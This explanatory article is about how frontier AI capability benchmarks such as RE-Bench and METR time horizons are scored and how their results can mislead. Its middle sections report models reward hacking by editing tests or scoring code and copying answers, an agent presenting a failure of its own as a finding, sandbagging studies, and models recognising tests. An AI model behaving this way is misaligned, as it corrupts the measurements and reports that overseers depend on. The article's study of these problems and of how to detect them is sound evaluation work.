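Suppose a script takes 800 seconds at the start, the reference solution takes 200, and an agent gets it down to 400. The score uses the logarithm of the time, so the agent gets log(800/400) / log(800/200), or 0.5. On a plain scale of seconds, it would get 0.67. With the logarithm, every halving of the running time earns the same credit, which is sensible because the first savings are usually the easiest. Solutions faster than the reference score above 1, so one that takes 100 seconds scores 1.5.

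The score also depends on how much effort went into the reference solution. If the expert had settled for a solution that ran in 400 seconds, the same agent would have scored 1 instead of 0.5. An average over the seven problems therefore depends partly on seven reference solutions of varying quality.

### Why the time budget matters

An agent often finishes quickly and can start again from scratch, while a person starts slowly and builds on what they have learned. An invented example shows how this difference can change which scores higher.

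Suppose an agent needs 30 minutes per attempt. One attempt in five scores 0.6 and the others score 0.1. The agent makes as many attempts as the time allows and keeps the best one.

| Time budget | Agent's attempts | Agent's expected best score | Expert's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 2 hours | 4 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 8 hours | 16 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The agent outscores the expert with the two shorter budgets but scores lower with the longest. More attempts make the agent more likely to reach 0.6 but never take it higher, whereas the expert is still improving. Reporting only the two-hour result would make the agent look like the better researcher.

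The assumptions are roughly realistic. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Kwa and colleagues note that keeping the best of several attempts can substantially improve results on some of these tasks. That works when the agent can check its own score, which is seldom possible in real research.

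Agents and humans given equal time can also differ in cost. Kwa and colleagues estimated that more than 80% of successful agent runs across their whole set of tasks cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would. A laboratory choosing between an agent and a human might reasonably compare what each could do for the same money, a comparison that RE-Bench's eight-hour limit doesn't provide.

### Passing and failing

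For its main results, METR reduces each run to a pass or a fail. The pass mark is the average score of the people who worked on the problem for seven to nine hours.

Experts who use the full time reach the average expert score in only about half of their attempts, or fewer if a few outstanding attempts pull the average up. A model with a 50% success rate is therefore roughly level with the experts, and one with a 97% success rate nearly always beats their average.

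A pass rate gives no indication of the margin, though. Suppose the pass mark is 0.60 and two agents make four attempts each.

| | Scores | Average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.61, 0.62, 0.63, 0.30 | 0.54 | 75% |
| Agent B | 0.59, 0.58, 0.59, 1.30 | 0.77 | 25% |

Agent A looks three times as good, but Agent B produced the only result that improves much on human work. Agent B may matter more to someone worried about AI accelerating research, because one excellent method that everyone can reuse helps a laboratory more than many average ones.

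When Kwa and colleagues kept the continuous scores to estimate how long a task models could handle, their estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from just under one hour to nearly two. They think this method extracts more information from the RE-Bench problems but overstates recent models' abilities, since averaging half the score is easier than matching human performance half the time.

### Success rates from 2025 to 2026

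AIMS Lab calculated the rates below from METR's published run logs. The dates show when METR added each model to its page on time horizons.

| Model | Date added | Success rate on RE-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 19 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 44 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 62 |
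| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | 35 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97 |

Scores for Anthropic's models rose from 3% to 97% in about ten months, but scores for OpenAI's models fell between GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's later models were probably not worse at engineering. Chance, a poorly suited scaffold, or stricter treatment of cheating could each have lowered their scores.

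The newest models in AIMS Lab's table are Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which are several generations behind the best models of December 2026. Success rates would probably not be very informative for those newer models, but continuous scores still could be. Two models that always pass may differ greatly in how far they surpass the experts, and most of the seven problems allow scores above the pass mark.

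METR now runs each of the seven tasks six times, so a model's rate comes from about 42 runs. The repeated runs mostly show how reliably the model solves the same seven problems, each of which accounts for a seventh of the score.

A success rate of 43% could mean that a model always solves three of the seven problems and never solves the other four. If those seven were a random sample of research-engineering problems, the share of all such problems that the model can solve could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 82%. Even a perfect result would leave a lot of doubt, because a model that can solve 65% of such problems would have about a 5% chance of solving all seven.

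METR chose seven problems that fit into a day and that a program can score, so they are not a random sample of AI research. Most involve small language models or fast code, and none involve, say, image generation or robotics. RE-Bench can show that a model does certain kinds of engineering at an expert level, but a claim about AI research as a whole needs other evidence.

### The time horizon

METR also uses RE-Bench to calculate time horizons, the kind of measure AISI used to estimate progress in cyber skills. Task length is the time a person needs to complete a task, and a model's 50% horizon is the length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Kwa and colleagues first calculated it from 170 tasks. Seven came from RE-Bench, and 66 were simple steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds. The other 97 take from a minute to 30 hours and came from HCAST, METR's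 collection of tasks in software, machine learning and security.

METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t))).

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve resembles the one researchers used to find informative biology questions, but METR fixes each task's difficulty in advance from human times instead of estimating it from the models' results.

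A hypothetical model with a horizon of two hours and β = 0.8, using natural logarithms, has a 50% chance of succeeding on a two-hour task, 75% on a half-hour task and 25% on an eight-hour one. Setting the probability to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

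A two-hour horizon is a point on a fitted curve, and a model with that horizon will fail some shorter tasks and complete some longer ones. The horizon is not the longest task the model can do, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page describes it that way in one place. It also doesn't mean that the model works by itself for two hours.

RE-Bench matters to this calculation because long tasks are scarce. In the first version, its seven problems made up half of the 14 tasks rated at eight hours or more. METR rates most HCAST tasks by averaging the times of the people who succeeded. But RE-Bench problems have no natural end, so METR rates each at eight hours, the time it gave people, and counts a model as successful if its score matches their average.

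Human times can also mislead. When Kwa and colleagues applied the same method to the contractors, they measured a time horizon of about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid the contractors for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early. Still, a model with an eight-hour horizon is not simply equivalent to a contractor with eight hours to spend.

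METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number of long ones to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. In that release, o3's horizon was about two hours, GPT-5's about three and a half hours, and Claude Opus 4.5's 5 hours and 20 minutes. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under three hours to over twelve. These figures are also approximate because in March 2026 METR corrected another mistake in its calculations.

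Changing the tasks also changed the apparent pace of progress. For models released since 2023, the horizon doubled every 165 days on the old task set and every 131 days on the new one. Most of the models were the same in both estimates, so the difference comes mainly from the choice of tasks.

*How to game the METR plot*, a critique from around the time METR tested Opus 4.5, argues that the measure is fragile because it includes so few long tasks. One or two extra successes, especially on the eight-hour RE-Bench problems, can lengthen a model's horizon considerably. The critique adds that a developer could raise a model's horizon by training it on machine-learning and security exercises, without improving it generally. METR's wide confidence intervals support the first point. The charge of gaming is harder to assess, because developers have good commercial reasons to train models in these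 skills anyway.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon estimates and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kwa and colleagues had predicted that AI research would probably become substantially automated once horizons reached tens of hours. The measure therefore becomes unreliable just below the range they considered most important.

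### Cheating on RE-Bench

A model that passes the tests described so far has often not solved the problem. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the intended task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from June 2025, reports many examples. Some models changed the tests or the scoring code. Others found the answer that the scoring program used for checking and submitted it as their own.

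OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST and at least 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, including every run on one RE-Bench problem. These figures come from a version that METR tested before release, but METR saw similar behaviour in the public one.

METR suggests several reasons for the difference. On RE-Bench, the model could see the whole scoring function, which made it easier to get around and may have prompted the model to try. The problems are also harder, so honest work is less likely to succeed, and the two sets of tests used different scaffolds. METR did not run an experiment to separate these causes. One option would be to hide the scoring function on half of the runs, although an agent that cannot measure its progress would also find honest optimisation harder.

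Training may be a more general cause. Developers often reward models for high scores in environments much like RE-Bench, so a model that learned to exploit a scoring program during training would tend to do the same on the benchmark.

The simplest innocent explanation is that o3 misunderstood the task. To test this, METR asked o3, after it had planned one of these exploits, whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered no all ten times. On some other tasks, o3 reliably judged its actions acceptable, so misunderstanding may explain part of the behaviour.

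Asking o3 not to cheat barely helped. METR added four different instructions to the problem of speeding up a fine-tuning script and ran o3 20 times with each. Three of them told o3 to use the intended method, not to cheat, or not to reward hack, and most of those runs still began with a plan to cheat. The fourth presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, and o3 planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs. METR acknowledges that this story was contrived enough for o3 to see through, so o3 might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

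METR knows of only one case of a person cheating this way on the same tasks, even though people could earn more for better scores. People do have simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR has occasionally caught them doing that.

### Finding the cheats

METR used two methods to find suspicious runs, then reviewed those runs manually. On RE-Bench, it looked for implausibly high scores. It found cheating among the top scores on three groups of problems, so it read every o3 run on them. This turned up far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed without producing unusual scores.

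HCAST scores cannot exceed 1, so cheating there looks like any other success. METR instead had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the records and flag suspicious behaviour. Both methods raised many false alarms.

METR compared the two methods on a set of RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Together they found five cases. Both methods found two of them, the model reviewer alone found another two, and the score check alone found one.

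A standard method for estimating animal populations gives a rough estimate of how many cases both searches missed. If the searches were independent, the total would be about 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, leaving one undetected. But they were probably not independent, since both searches could easily catch a blatant cheat and may miss a subtle one. The true number could be higher, and METR says that its counts may be significant underestimates.

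Evaluators can also look for cheating by reading a model's private reasoning. METR wrote instructions for an automated classifier, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's earlier queries to o3. OpenAI then sent METR the reasoning from the 15 most suspicious cases and from ten others chosen at random. METR confirmed that the flagged cases contained reasoning about cheating. This is good evidence that the classifier is accurate about the cases it rates most suspicious, but ten random cases are too few to show how many it missed. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025*, a similar review of GPT-5's reasoning also detected many cases of cheating.

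Reward hacking is sometimes hard to identify, even on a careful reading. In the problem about programming contests, o3 often assumed that its files contained the answers and wrote code to read them, but the files contained no answers. METR counted this as reward hacking because the behavior probably came from training. It excluded the restricted-architecture problem from its analysis because models often used forbidden operations there, and METR could not tell whether they were breaking the rule deliberately or had forgotten it.

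### What cheating does to the scores

METR checks for cheating that earns a good score and excludes it from its published measurements of ability. The method of exclusion affects the result. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a problem, solving it honestly twice, failing four times and cheating successfully four times.

| Treatment of the cheating runs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 60% |
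| Leave them out | 33% |
| Count them as failures | 20% |

Counting cheats as successes overstates the agent's engineering skill. Counting them as failures may understate it, since the agent might have solved the problem if it had tried. Leaving those runs out is sound only if the agent would have done as well in them as in the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Measuring how well the agent does without cheating would require new runs in which cheating was impossible.

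Published RE-Bench success rates conflict for some models, perhaps because the sources treated cheating runs differently. Kwa and colleagues report 40% for o3 and 27% for o4-mini, while AIMS Lab reports 19% and 18%. The two sources agree to within a point for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1. If METR reclassified cheating runs as failures before it released the logs, one would expect a large drop for o3. But the cause is uncertain, and a change in the runs or tasks could have had the same effect.

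METR considered the cheating it had seen relatively harmless in itself, because the models described their methods openly and the resulting programs usually broke in obvious ways. Its greater worry was that cheating could hold back automated research on safety more than on capabilities. Capabilities research often has a clear measure, such as running time or loss, so people can fix the scoring and carry on, while safety research has fewer such measures.

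Training models not to cheat may also make the remaining cases harder to find. METR cites OpenAI's finding that a model trained this way sometimes cheats in cleverer ways that the monitor can't detect. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean either that newer models cheat less or that reviewers are missing more of it.

### Research without a scoring program

A model can also pass automatic tests without cheating and still produce work that nobody would accept. In 2025, METR ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks from open-source projects. The agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review. The tasks came from a randomised trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Both results are for early-2025 systems, and today's are much better, but automatic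 scoring in general can still pass work that a reviewer would reject.

To estimate how far METR's tasks are from ordinary work, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make a task messy, such as a limited resource or a situation that changes by itself, and counted how many each task had. HCAST and RE-Bench tasks averaged 3.2, and none exceeded 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. On HCAST, each additional feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points beyond what task length would predict.

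Models had nevertheless improved about as quickly on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, which is evidence against the view that progress is confined to neat exercises. METR's set contained no tasks as messy as a research paper, so this evidence doesn't cover them.

Epoch AI has instead tested models on its own work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Its researchers graded the results against the requirements they would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

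They warn that a task scored at 65% is still a failed task. The models may have met the easier requirements, and a person would have to find and correct every remaining mistake. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other models. It gave them too little room to write, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. On RE-Bench, a mistake like that would usually lower the agent's score and prompt it to look for the cause, but in a real experiment the agent has to suspect the result without a score to alert it.

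Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard on any task. The six included the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the organisation's general ranking.

However, there are only a few tasks, all from a single organisation, much of whose work is not AI research. The headline result also depends partly on which tasks were selected. Before the October test, Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks once models can do them, models will keep failing all the remaining tasks, however much of the organisation's work they take over.

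Epoch AI has a separate test of AI research itself, InnovationEval. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that it cannot, based on what the study calls early evidence. This is compatible with Opus 4.6's 97% on RE-Bench, because a model can outperform the average expert on a day's engineering with a clear target and still be unable to run a research programme.

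## How test conditions change a score

METR and Anthropic both ran Claude Sonnet 3.6 on the same subset of RE-Bench problems. METR got a score of 0.51 and Anthropic got 0.21, where 1 matches an expert's reference solution. Anthropic's score for the newer Sonnet 3.7 was 0.24, so changing the tester made about ten times as much difference as changing the model. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, uses these figures to argue that developers often underestimate what their models can do and publish too little for outsiders to judge by how much.

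Anthropic said that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that the company's elicitation was worse. He accepts that there may have been a good reason, but objects that Anthropic did not give one. His most extreme example is a set of cyber tests on which a Meta model scored 5%, then 100% when other researchers repeated them with better elicitation. The model was not dangerous, but Meta's tests could not have shown that. Stein-Perlman calls his examples cherry-picked, because public information does not allow a systematic check, so they do not establish how common such large errors are.

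### Tools and token budgets

If testers leave out an important tool, such as a web browser or a debugger, the model may fail a task that it could complete if an ordinary user added the tool. Stein-Perlman also mentions models that give up early or put a correct answer in the wrong format, problems that users can often fix.

The token budget, which limits how much text a model can read and write during a run, has been studied more carefully. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the budgets on five public benchmarks well above their usual limits and measured the gain in score for six models. They also let the models submit more than one answer and summarise their earlier work when memory ran short.

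| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
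| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. Budgets for the two software benchmarks were already large, so there was less to gain from raising them. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, but raising it more than 600-fold made almost no difference. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an exploit.

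Models solve more cyber tasks when given more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues studied ten models on AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that in an earlier study by AISI and Irregular, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. At that rate, AISI notes, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which could take it past a capability threshold. The average run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10, though testers need many runs.

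A fixed token budget lowers scores most on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs, so agents are most likely to run out on the longest tasks. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

This also distorts time horizons, which depend on success at long tasks. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased AISI's estimate of the best models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since AISI says the longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours. Newer models gained more from the larger budget, which made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, equivalent to a doubling time about 38% shorter.

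*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), which examines agents tasked with improving other models, found less benefit from extra tokens. On the hardest target, a set of competition mathematics problems, about 14 million extra tokens led to one more correct answer, which was within the noise. The paper concludes that extra tokens help an agent refine its strategy but not find a better one. This is plausible for research tasks, so AISI's cyber results may not carry over to benchmarks like RE-Bench.

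How much testers should spend depends on the threat model, such as whether the attacker is a person with little money or a well-funded group. Irregular has proposed reporting the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a run costs $10 and works one time in ten, each success costs $100. This figure is more useful than a success rate alone for judging an attacker's options, but only if testers report their limits. AISI observed in March 2026 that some organisations had begun to do so, but not consistently.

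### Repeated attempts

If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on any independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. So two reports could correctly score the same model at 20% with one attempt per task and 67% with five.

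Developers have differed on whether to report scores from one attempt or several. Anthropic once planned to give models ten attempts at AI-research tasks and count one success as a pass, reasoning that someone could easily improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. Stein-Perlman writes that by June 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI were allowing one attempt. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated it with several attempts and got about 0.72.

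The formula works for a single task, but it can badly overstate the gain on a whole benchmark. The table shows three imaginary benchmarks on which a model averages 20%.

| How the model does on single attempts | Tasks solved at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|
| 20% success on every task | 67% |
| 40% on half the tasks, never on the rest | 46% |
| Always on a fifth of the tasks, never on the rest | 20% |

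Real benchmarks mix easy tasks with impossible ones, so the gain is usually smaller than the formula suggests. OpenAI's o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of its attempts on MLE-bench. From that average, the formula predicts 77% with eight attempts, but the measured figure was 34.1%.

More attempts help an attacker only if the attacker can recognise the one that worked. McFadyen and colleagues tested this by letting models submit answers repeatedly, sometimes telling them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an exploit has worked, so counting the best of many attempts is reasonable for cyber tests. A novice with ten conflicting answers about a failed experiment may need weeks in a laboratory to find the right one, so for biology the single-attempt score is often closer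 to what the person would get.

Testers can give a model ten attempts without using more tokens by splitting the same budget into shorter runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised the share of questions solved from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse because hard problems needed one long run. Readers therefore need to know both the number of attempts and the length of each.

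### Refusals and sandbagging

Better tools and larger budgets don't help if a model withholds an answer it could give. Testers can usually spot refusals and either count them as correct, as OpenAI does for its upper bounds in biology, or test a version of the model without the usual safeguards. Vague answers are harder to handle because a grader may mistake them for ignorance. The original WMDP scoring avoids both problems by using the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters, so the model can't refuse or answer vaguely.

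Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test, is troubling because the result can look like a real inability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that a team of testers could not reliably tell sandbagging models from ordinary ones. The sandbagging models were built for the experiment, so the finding doesn't show that released models sandbag.

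Psychologists use multiple-choice tests to detect people who are faking ignorance. Someone who doesn't know the answers should score about as well as chance, so a score far below chance suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that small language models told to underperform did not show this pattern. A WMDP score near 25%, the level expected from guessing, therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

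A model would also need a reason to behave differently on a test and a way to recognise one. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* quotes system card passages in which Anthropic's analysis suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use, even when it didn't mention this. The article agrees with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much. But testers who relied on models to write down their suspicions of being tested would miss some of these cases.

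### Sampling error

Even with perfect elicitation, a score depends on which questions the benchmark happens to include. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger set that could have appeared. If a model gets a fraction p of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is √(0.25/40), or about 8 percentage points, for a model that solves half of Cybench's 40 tasks, and about 1.4 points for one that correctly answers half of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly 35% to 65% for the Cybench score and from 47% to 53% for the WMDP score.

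The purpose of the test is to draw conclusions about hacking in general, so this error matters. Readers can ignore it if they only want to know how many of these 40 tasks a model can solve.

The standard error formula is unreliable for scores near 100%. Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran, and at p = 1 the formula gives a standard error of zero. But a model able to solve 92% of such tasks would have about a 5% chance of solving all 35, so the result is less certain than the formula implies.

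A score is less precise when questions are related, because a model that knows a topic will tend to get all the questions on it right. RippleBench's software found 584 topics in WMDP's biology questions. If the questions were divided evenly among those topics, and a model got either every question on a topic right or every one wrong, the benchmark would in effect have 584 questions and a standard error of 2.1 points. Miller measured the effect on a reading test with many questions about each passage. The standard error that accounted for this grouping was three times the one that treated the questions as independent.

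Repeated runs cause a similar mistake. Running an agent 30 times on 40 tasks produces 1,200 results, but the benchmark still has only 40 tasks. The correct calculation separates two sources of variation:

standard error = √((V + W/K)/n).

V measures how much the model's true success rate varies from task to task, W measures how much its results vary between runs of the same task, and K is the number of runs. More runs reduce only the error that comes from W. In Miller's worked example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. For a benchmark of 40 tasks, those values give the standard errors below, in percentage points.

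| Runs per task | Correct standard error | Standard error if each run counts as a new task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 4.6 | 0 |

Five runs are clearly better than one in this example, but beyond that the tester would learn more from new tasks.

A comparison between two models can be more precise than their individual scores because both models face the same questions. Suppose one model gets 60% of 400 questions right and another gets 65%. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 5-point difference has a standard error of 3.4 points and could easily be chance. But if the stronger model alone solved 30 of the questions and the weaker model alone solved 10, the standard error is only 1.6 points, and the stronger model's lead is convincing. This calculation needs the results for each question, which a table of overall scores doesn't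 provide.

Leaderboard readers also make many comparisons at once, so some gaps will look meaningful by chance. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such calculations, reanalyses one public comparison of language models. A third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

### Contamination and the cost of secrecy

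Contamination happens because developers train models on web text, where benchmark questions often end up along with solutions and discussions. Exact copies are fairly easy to find and remove, but a blog post that explains the answer in different words is much harder to spot and may help a model just as much.

Using recent questions is the simplest defence against memorisation, because a model cannot have memorised a competition task published after its training data ended. This protection ends once developers train models on later data, as happened with Cybench. Replacing the questions each year restores it, but a new set may be harder or easier than the old one, so scores from different years are difficult to compare.

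Some benchmarks include a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and discard any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on the files. Adding the string takes almost no effort and lets the benchmark stay public, but the method relies on developers to do the filtering. It also fails when someone copies a question without the marker.

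Private questions offer the strongest protection, but it is incomplete, because a tester who uses a developer's servers still has to send the questions there. For dangerous capabilities, privacy also keeps hazardous material away from people who might misuse it. However, outsiders can't check a private test. Because WMDP's questions were public, O'Brien and colleagues could show that 405 of them were guessable, and Epoch AI found CyberGym's vague descriptions by looking at them.

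Secrecy about methods adds to the problem. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that when companies search for harmful behaviour privately, they often publish only short summaries that nobody could use to repeat the work. *Audit Cards* (2025) finds that most evaluation reports leave out important context, such as the evaluators' conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. A benchmark's owner could keep the questions private but let independent experts inspect a sample, and could publish the token limits, the number of attempts and how refusals are treated without revealing the questions.

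### Saturation

Recent and private questions are supposed to prevent memorisation and keep a benchmark useful for longer. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) looked for evidence of this in 60 widely used text benchmarks and found that 29 showed high or very high saturation.

Their measure compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in that gap:

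saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference.

When the gap is small relative to the uncertainty, the result is close to 1. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or above as high. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they calculate the standard error as if a test with n questions had only √n questions.

Adjusting the number of questions has a large effect on the saturation score. Suppose the best model scores 95% on a 400-question benchmark and the fifth-best scores 91%. With the adjustment, the test counts as having 20 questions and its saturation is 0.78, which is high. Without the adjustment, its saturation is 0.007, which is very low. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks stayed largely the same, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. Their evidence about which benchmarks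 are more saturated is therefore stronger than their evidence for the headline claim that nearly half are saturated.

Age and size were the best predictors of saturation. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and those with more questions less so. Benchmarks that experts had written or selected were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of comparable age, although age differences between the groups make this hard to establish firmly. Benchmarks with open-ended questions did not saturate more slowly than multiple-choice ones.

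Akhtar and colleagues found no benefit from hiding test data, and they advise benchmark authors not to rely on it. But only four of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private, which is too few to rule out a benefit. If two of those four were saturated, the true saturation rate among private benchmarks could be anywhere from 7% to 93%. The study is still good evidence that privacy doesn't guarantee a benchmark will stay useful for long, since a model can become good enough to answer questions it has never seen.

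When benchmarks saturate, developers have to rely on other evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated by the time it assessed Claude Opus 4.6, and it based its conclusion that the model could not easily replace entry-level researchers mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

The records of test runs may reveal more about a model's ability than its scores do. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether the way models solve easy problems can predict how they will do on hard ones. The researchers used only successful runs on problems that the three best earlier models had all solved, taken from benchmarks that included Cybench. Another language model then compared the runs in pairs and judged which showed more ability. Predictions based on these judgments had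 about a fifth of the error of a baseline that used scores alone.

That baseline is easy to beat, because it assumes each new model is only as good as the average model from the previous half-year. The method also failed seriously when judges calibrated on late-2024 models underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which worked in an unfamiliar way. Warnings matter most when the way models work changes suddenly, so the method is more promising as a supplement to harder tests than as a replacement. For cyber tasks, predictions were much worse without access to the models' reasoning and tool use, and outsiders often can't see the full reasoning of closed models.

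### General ability

A precise, uncontaminated score may still measure something broader than the benchmark's name suggests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) combined 12 ordinary benchmarks into a single measure of general capability and compared it with scores on many safety benchmarks across dozens of models. Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its higher scores on those benchmarks as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

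WMDP differs because a higher score indicates less safety. Ren and colleagues reversed its scale so that more correct answers gave a lower safety score, and found correlations with general capability between −81% and −88%, meaning that more capable models tended to know more of the hazardous material. They conclude that WMDP is not prone to safetywashing, since making a model more capable lowers its safety score.

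That is true, but the test on withheld questions left doubt about whether WMDP measures anything specific to weapons, and such a strong correlation adds to that doubt. The correlation probably overstates the overlap among leading models, because the comparison included some very small, weak models that would score poorly on almost any test.

Because WMDP scores are linked to general ability, they are useful for spotting exceptions, such as a strong model with a low score. Its developer may have filtered the training data or removed hazardous knowledge after training, or the test may have failed to draw that knowledge out. All three would produce the same low score, but only the first two would make the model safer.

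## From a score to a judgement of risk

Judging risk from a score means drawing conclusions about harm in the world from how a model did on a test. Steph Batalis, a biochemist at the Georgetown University research centre CSET, suggests in *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026) that people should read safety tests as they would laboratory experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports.

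In one of her examples, someone who can't name the capital of Laos may still pick Vientiane from a list that also contains London, Paris and Rome, so multiple-choice and open-ended questions give different evidence about what the person knows. Similarly, finding an error planted in a published laboratory procedure doesn't show that a model can help someone whose own experiment has failed.

### Four inferences

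Judging risk from a score takes four inferences, and benchmarks mainly help with the first one in the table.

| Inference | Evidence it needs | What a benchmark supplies |
|---|---|---|
| From a score to ability on tasks of that kind | Enough representative tasks, good elicitation, no contamination | Most of it, if testers publish their conditions |
| From ability on such tasks to ability in a real attempt | Comparisons of test results with performance in realistic conditions | A little, when the tasks are realistic |
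| From ability to uplift over other resources | Trials of people with and without the model | Nothing directly |
| From uplift to the likelihood and size of harm | Knowledge of who might try, what barriers remain and what damage would follow | Nothing |

The four break-ins examined in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) show that ability on computer security tests carries over to real attempts to some extent.

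Biology is less clear. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno's article for the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology task, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% would succeed without the model, about 34% would succeed with it. But these people only wrote protocols, and in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, AI made no significant difference to whether participants completed the core tasks.

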